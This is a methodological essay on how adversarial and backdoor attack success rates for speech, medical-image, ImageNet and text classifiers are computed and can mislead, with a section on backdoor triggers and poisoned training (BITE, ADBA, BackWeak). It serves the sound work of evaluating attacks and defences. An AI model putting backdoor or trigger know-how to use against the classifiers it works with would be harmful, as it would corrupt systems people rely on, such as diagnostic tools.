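In the speech study by Vadillo and colleagues, the average fooling rate hid large differences between classes. In the run where "up" was the dominant label, none of the "up" clips that the classifier had originally labelled correctly changed label, while the fooling rate was 67% for "off", 50% for "go" and 18% for "yes". Across the ten unrestricted runs, the rate within the dominant class was practically zero for most perturbations.

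The exceptions are the two runs in which "left" and "unknown" were both dominant. The fooling rate was 4% for "left" clips and 26% for "unknown" clips in one run, and 2% and 15% in the other. Evidently, an input from one dominant class can still move to the other.

The same perturbations have a mean fooling rate of 37.94% when the dominant classes are included and 41.68% when they are left out. If one of twelve equal classes had no successes, leaving it out would multiply the average by 12/11, raising 37.94% to 41.4%.

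Vadillo and colleagues also report a third figure, 44.97%, which excludes "silence" as well. Only 11% to 18% of the "silence" clips changed label in these runs, although "silence" was never dominant. A low rate within a class therefore doesn't prove that the class is attracting other inputs. To show that, one also has to check which labels the other inputs received.

The fooling rate counts only the clips that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack, which were 85.52% of the test set. A fooling rate of 37.94% therefore means that the average perturbation introduced errors on about 32% of all the clips.

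Per-class rates can also reveal a weakness that remains after a defence. Hirano and colleagues retrained their retinal-scan network on perturbed images, and the fooling rate of a new universal perturbation fell from 70.2% to 13.1%. But under attack, the retrained network still misclassified about 40% of the normal retinas as having diabetic macular edema, a swelling of the retina. Normal retinas are a quarter of the test images, so they account for about 10 of the remaining 13 percentage points.

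### Two classes and unequal classes

With two equally common classes, a fooling rate of 50% may mean that the classifier gave every input the same label after the attack, while a targeted success rate of 50% over all inputs may mean that the attack changed none of the classifier's predictions.

Hirano and colleagues tested an untargeted attack on seven networks using 540 chest X-rays, half normal and half pneumonia. Under the $L_2$ version of the attack, VGG16 labelled most of the images as pneumonia and VGG19 labelled most of them as normal, so neither was of any use for diagnosis. Yet the untargeted attack had fooling rates of 49% to 50% on these two networks, which makes them look like the most robust of the seven, and Hirano and colleagues describe them as relatively robust.

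On the other five networks, the fooling rate was between 68% and 82%. A perturbation that changed labels in only one direction could fool the network on at most about 50% of images, because only about half start with each label. On Inception V3, where the rate was 81.7%, well over a quarter of all images must have changed labels in the opposite direction to the rest. A shift shared by every input, as in a linear classifier, can't change labels in both directions. So this network didn't have one dominant label, and its confusion matrix, which counts how often each true class receives each label, shows errors in both classes.

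After five rounds of retraining against universal perturbations, the fooling rate on Inception V3 fell from 81.7% to 46.7%. This drop overstates the improvement, because under a new attack the retrained network labelled most images as normal and so would miss most cases of pneumonia. Retraining against targeted attacks worked much better. Success in forcing the label "pneumonia" fell from about 95% to about 50%, the rate expected with no attack, and most images kept their original labels.

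When classes differ in size, the fooling rate also depends on which label the attack produces most often. Only 39 of the 3,015 skin test images are dermatofibroma, so if the classifier were perfectly accurate, making it label every image dermatofibroma would change 99% of the labels. Making it label every image nevus would change only 33%. Hirano and colleagues suggest that this is why their untargeted attack on Inception V3, which had a fooling rate of 92.2%, sent most skin images to dermatofibroma or another rare class.

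Retraining lowered that rate to 82.1%, and melanoma became the dominant label. Classifying every image as melanoma can change at most about 89% of the labels if the classifier is accurate, so some of the apparent improvement may come from the switch to a more common label.

### The convention in backdoor research

In a backdoor attack, the attacker tampers with a classifier's training so that a chosen pattern, the trigger, makes the classifier output a target class. Researchers usually report an attack success rate, and many exclude inputs that belong to the target class from it. For example, *BITE* (2022), which studies text classifiers, defines the rate over test texts whose true label isn't the target.

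This makes a large difference in sentiment analysis, where there are often only two labels. *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems* (2019) aims to make a classifier label negative film reviews as positive. The success rate is the share of 300 test reviews containing the trigger that the classifier misclassifies as positive. Including reviews that were already positive would add easy successes.

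Some definitions of success rate don't say whether they exclude samples that already belong to the target class. *Mitigating backdoor attacks in LSTM-based Text Classification Systems by Backdoor Keyword Identification* (2020) defines success as the share of samples with the trigger that the classifier assigns to the target class. It adjusts its attacks on four text datasets so that each reaches at least 90%. If the samples included the target class in its natural proportion, a score of 90% would mean that the attack moved 80% of the texts from other classes in a balanced two-class dataset, but 89% in a dataset with 20 equal classes.

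Excluding inputs whose true class is the target can still leave inputs that the attack never moved, because the classifier may already give the target label to inputs of other classes. *BackWeak* (Wang and Zhao, 2025) reports an extreme case from a test of an earlier backdoor attack, ADBA, on 50 ImageNet classes. ADBA tampers with a large network so that a smaller network trained to imitate it will inherit the backdoor. One of these smaller networks had an attack success rate of 96.01%, measured only on images from outside the target class. But its accuracy on clean images was just 13.89%, and the trigger raised the share of images given the target label by only 8.55 percentage points. The network must therefore have given that label to roughly 87% of the images without the trigger.

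Wang and Zhao call this increase the trigger-induced target gain. It corrects for the baseline, but its maximum depends on how many inputs already have the target label. In a two-class problem with classes of equal size, even a perfect attack gains only 50 points. In this network, the trigger moved about two-thirds of the few images it could have moved, but the gain was under nine points.

A high score may also come from the trigger alone. Wang and Zhao applied the ADBA trigger to a CIFAR-10 network with no backdoor, and it still succeeded on 94.41% of the images outside the target class because it acted as a universal perturbation. Their own trigger succeeded on 4.89% before they tampered with the network and 99.97% afterwards, so the backdoor caused nearly all of its success. *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* (2022) makes the same kind of comparison for text,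 testing attacks on models trained with and without poisoned data to measure how many errors come from the backdoor.

### When targeted success and fooling rate disagree

In the all-to-one example with two classes, targeted success is 100% and the fooling rate is 50%. The fooling rate can also be the higher of the two, because an attack that misses its target may still change the label. Weng and colleagues measured both rates for their targeted attacks on ImageNet networks. The table gives averages over eight target classes for attacks that use the capped margin.

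| Attack | Targeted success | Fooling rate |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed perturbation, tested on the network it was made for (average of three networks) | 78.09% | 91.08% |
| Generator that receives the image, tested on the network it was trained on (average of three networks) | 70.04% | 93.84% |
| One fixed perturbation, made on ResNet-50 and tested on DenseNet-121 | 18.35% | 48.81% |
| One fixed perturbation, made on VGG-19 and tested on GoogleNet | 0.25% | 35.87% |

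In the last row, the fooling rate is more than 140 times the targeted success rate. The test set has 50,000 images, including 50 from each target class. On average, a perturbation gave the target label to about 125 images from other classes and changed the labels of about 17,900 images in total. An attacker who needs a particular label would consider this a failure, but someone who relies on the classifier would worry more about the 17,900 changes. Some of those labels were probably wrong before the attack.

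If a GoogLeNet had 70% accuracy and spread its errors evenly over the wrong classes, it would give any particular target label to about 0.03% of the other images. The attack produced the target label more often than that, but still very rarely. Random noise with the same budget changed 10.29% of labels on a GoogLeNet in the 2018 tests, so most of the 35.87% probably comes from the attack.

The two metrics can also rank attacks differently. The fixed perturbations had a higher targeted success rate than the generators but a lower fooling rate when both were tested on the networks they were made for.

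### When it is right to leave inputs out

A targeted attack doesn't need to change an input that the classifier already gives the target label. Hirano and Takemoto's search algorithm skips any training image that currently has that label, yet their success rate counts such images. To show that a perturbation can force the label $t$, it makes sense to test it only on inputs that don't already have that label. A test of whether it causes errors should also be limited to inputs that the classifier labeled correctly before the attack.

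Leaving out the inputs that the attack never moved is misleading if the claim is that the classifier breaks on all inputs. A perturbation that makes a two-class classifier label every picture as a dog scores 100% once the dog pictures are excluded, but it causes no errors on those pictures, which are half of the set. The attack's objective may still rise on them, since some divergences grow as the classifier becomes more certain of a label it has already given.

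Willmott and colleagues state in their abstract that their perturbation "causes misclassification when applied to any input to the classifier". Their best untargeted attack on MNIST's handwritten digits succeeded on 90.3% of the images that were classified correctly before the attack. With ten classes of similar size, the rate would be about 90% if every image received the same label, because images of that digit would still be classified correctly. Random labels would also give about 90%, so the success rate alone can't show whether a whole class of digits was unaffected.

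Another problem with excluding a dominant class is that nobody knows which class it is until the attack has finished. In the speech study, the dominant class changed from run to run, so the 41.68% averages results over different sets of classes. If people can choose which classes to exclude after seeing the results, they could also raise the score by dropping those on which the attack did badly. Vadillo and colleagues avoid this problem by publishing the figure for all classes alongside the others.

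### What to report

The most useful addition to a success rate is the confusion matrix before and after the attack. It shows which labels the classifier gives to inputs from each class and whether one label dominates. Hirano and colleagues publish such matrices with each row divided by the size of its class, so that a common class doesn't hide a rare one. Readers still need the class sizes to work out the overall rates and the baseline.

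Comparing the confusion matrices from before and after the attack can still miss some changes. If the predictions for five cat images change from "cat" to "dog" and those for five others change from "dog" to "cat", the matrix stays the same although ten labels have changed. A paper should therefore also give the fooling rate within each class or, better, a table for each true class that counts every pair of labels before and after the attack. Readers can calculate every rate discussed here from that table. With a thousand classes, the full table is too large to print, but the paper can list the most common labels before and after the attack, show how the fooling rate varies across classes, and publish the predictions as a file.

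Each success rate should come with the number of inputs counted and the rule for choosing them, including whether that rule uses the true class or the clean prediction. It should also come with the scores for no perturbation and for random noise of the same size, measured on the same inputs. In the cat and dog example, which lacks the noise control, the perturbation moved 27 of the 45 correctly labelled cats to "dog", or 60%, compared with 0% without it. All 40 correctly labelled dogs and the five cats already labelled "dog" kept their labels, and eight of the ten mislabelled dogs became correct.
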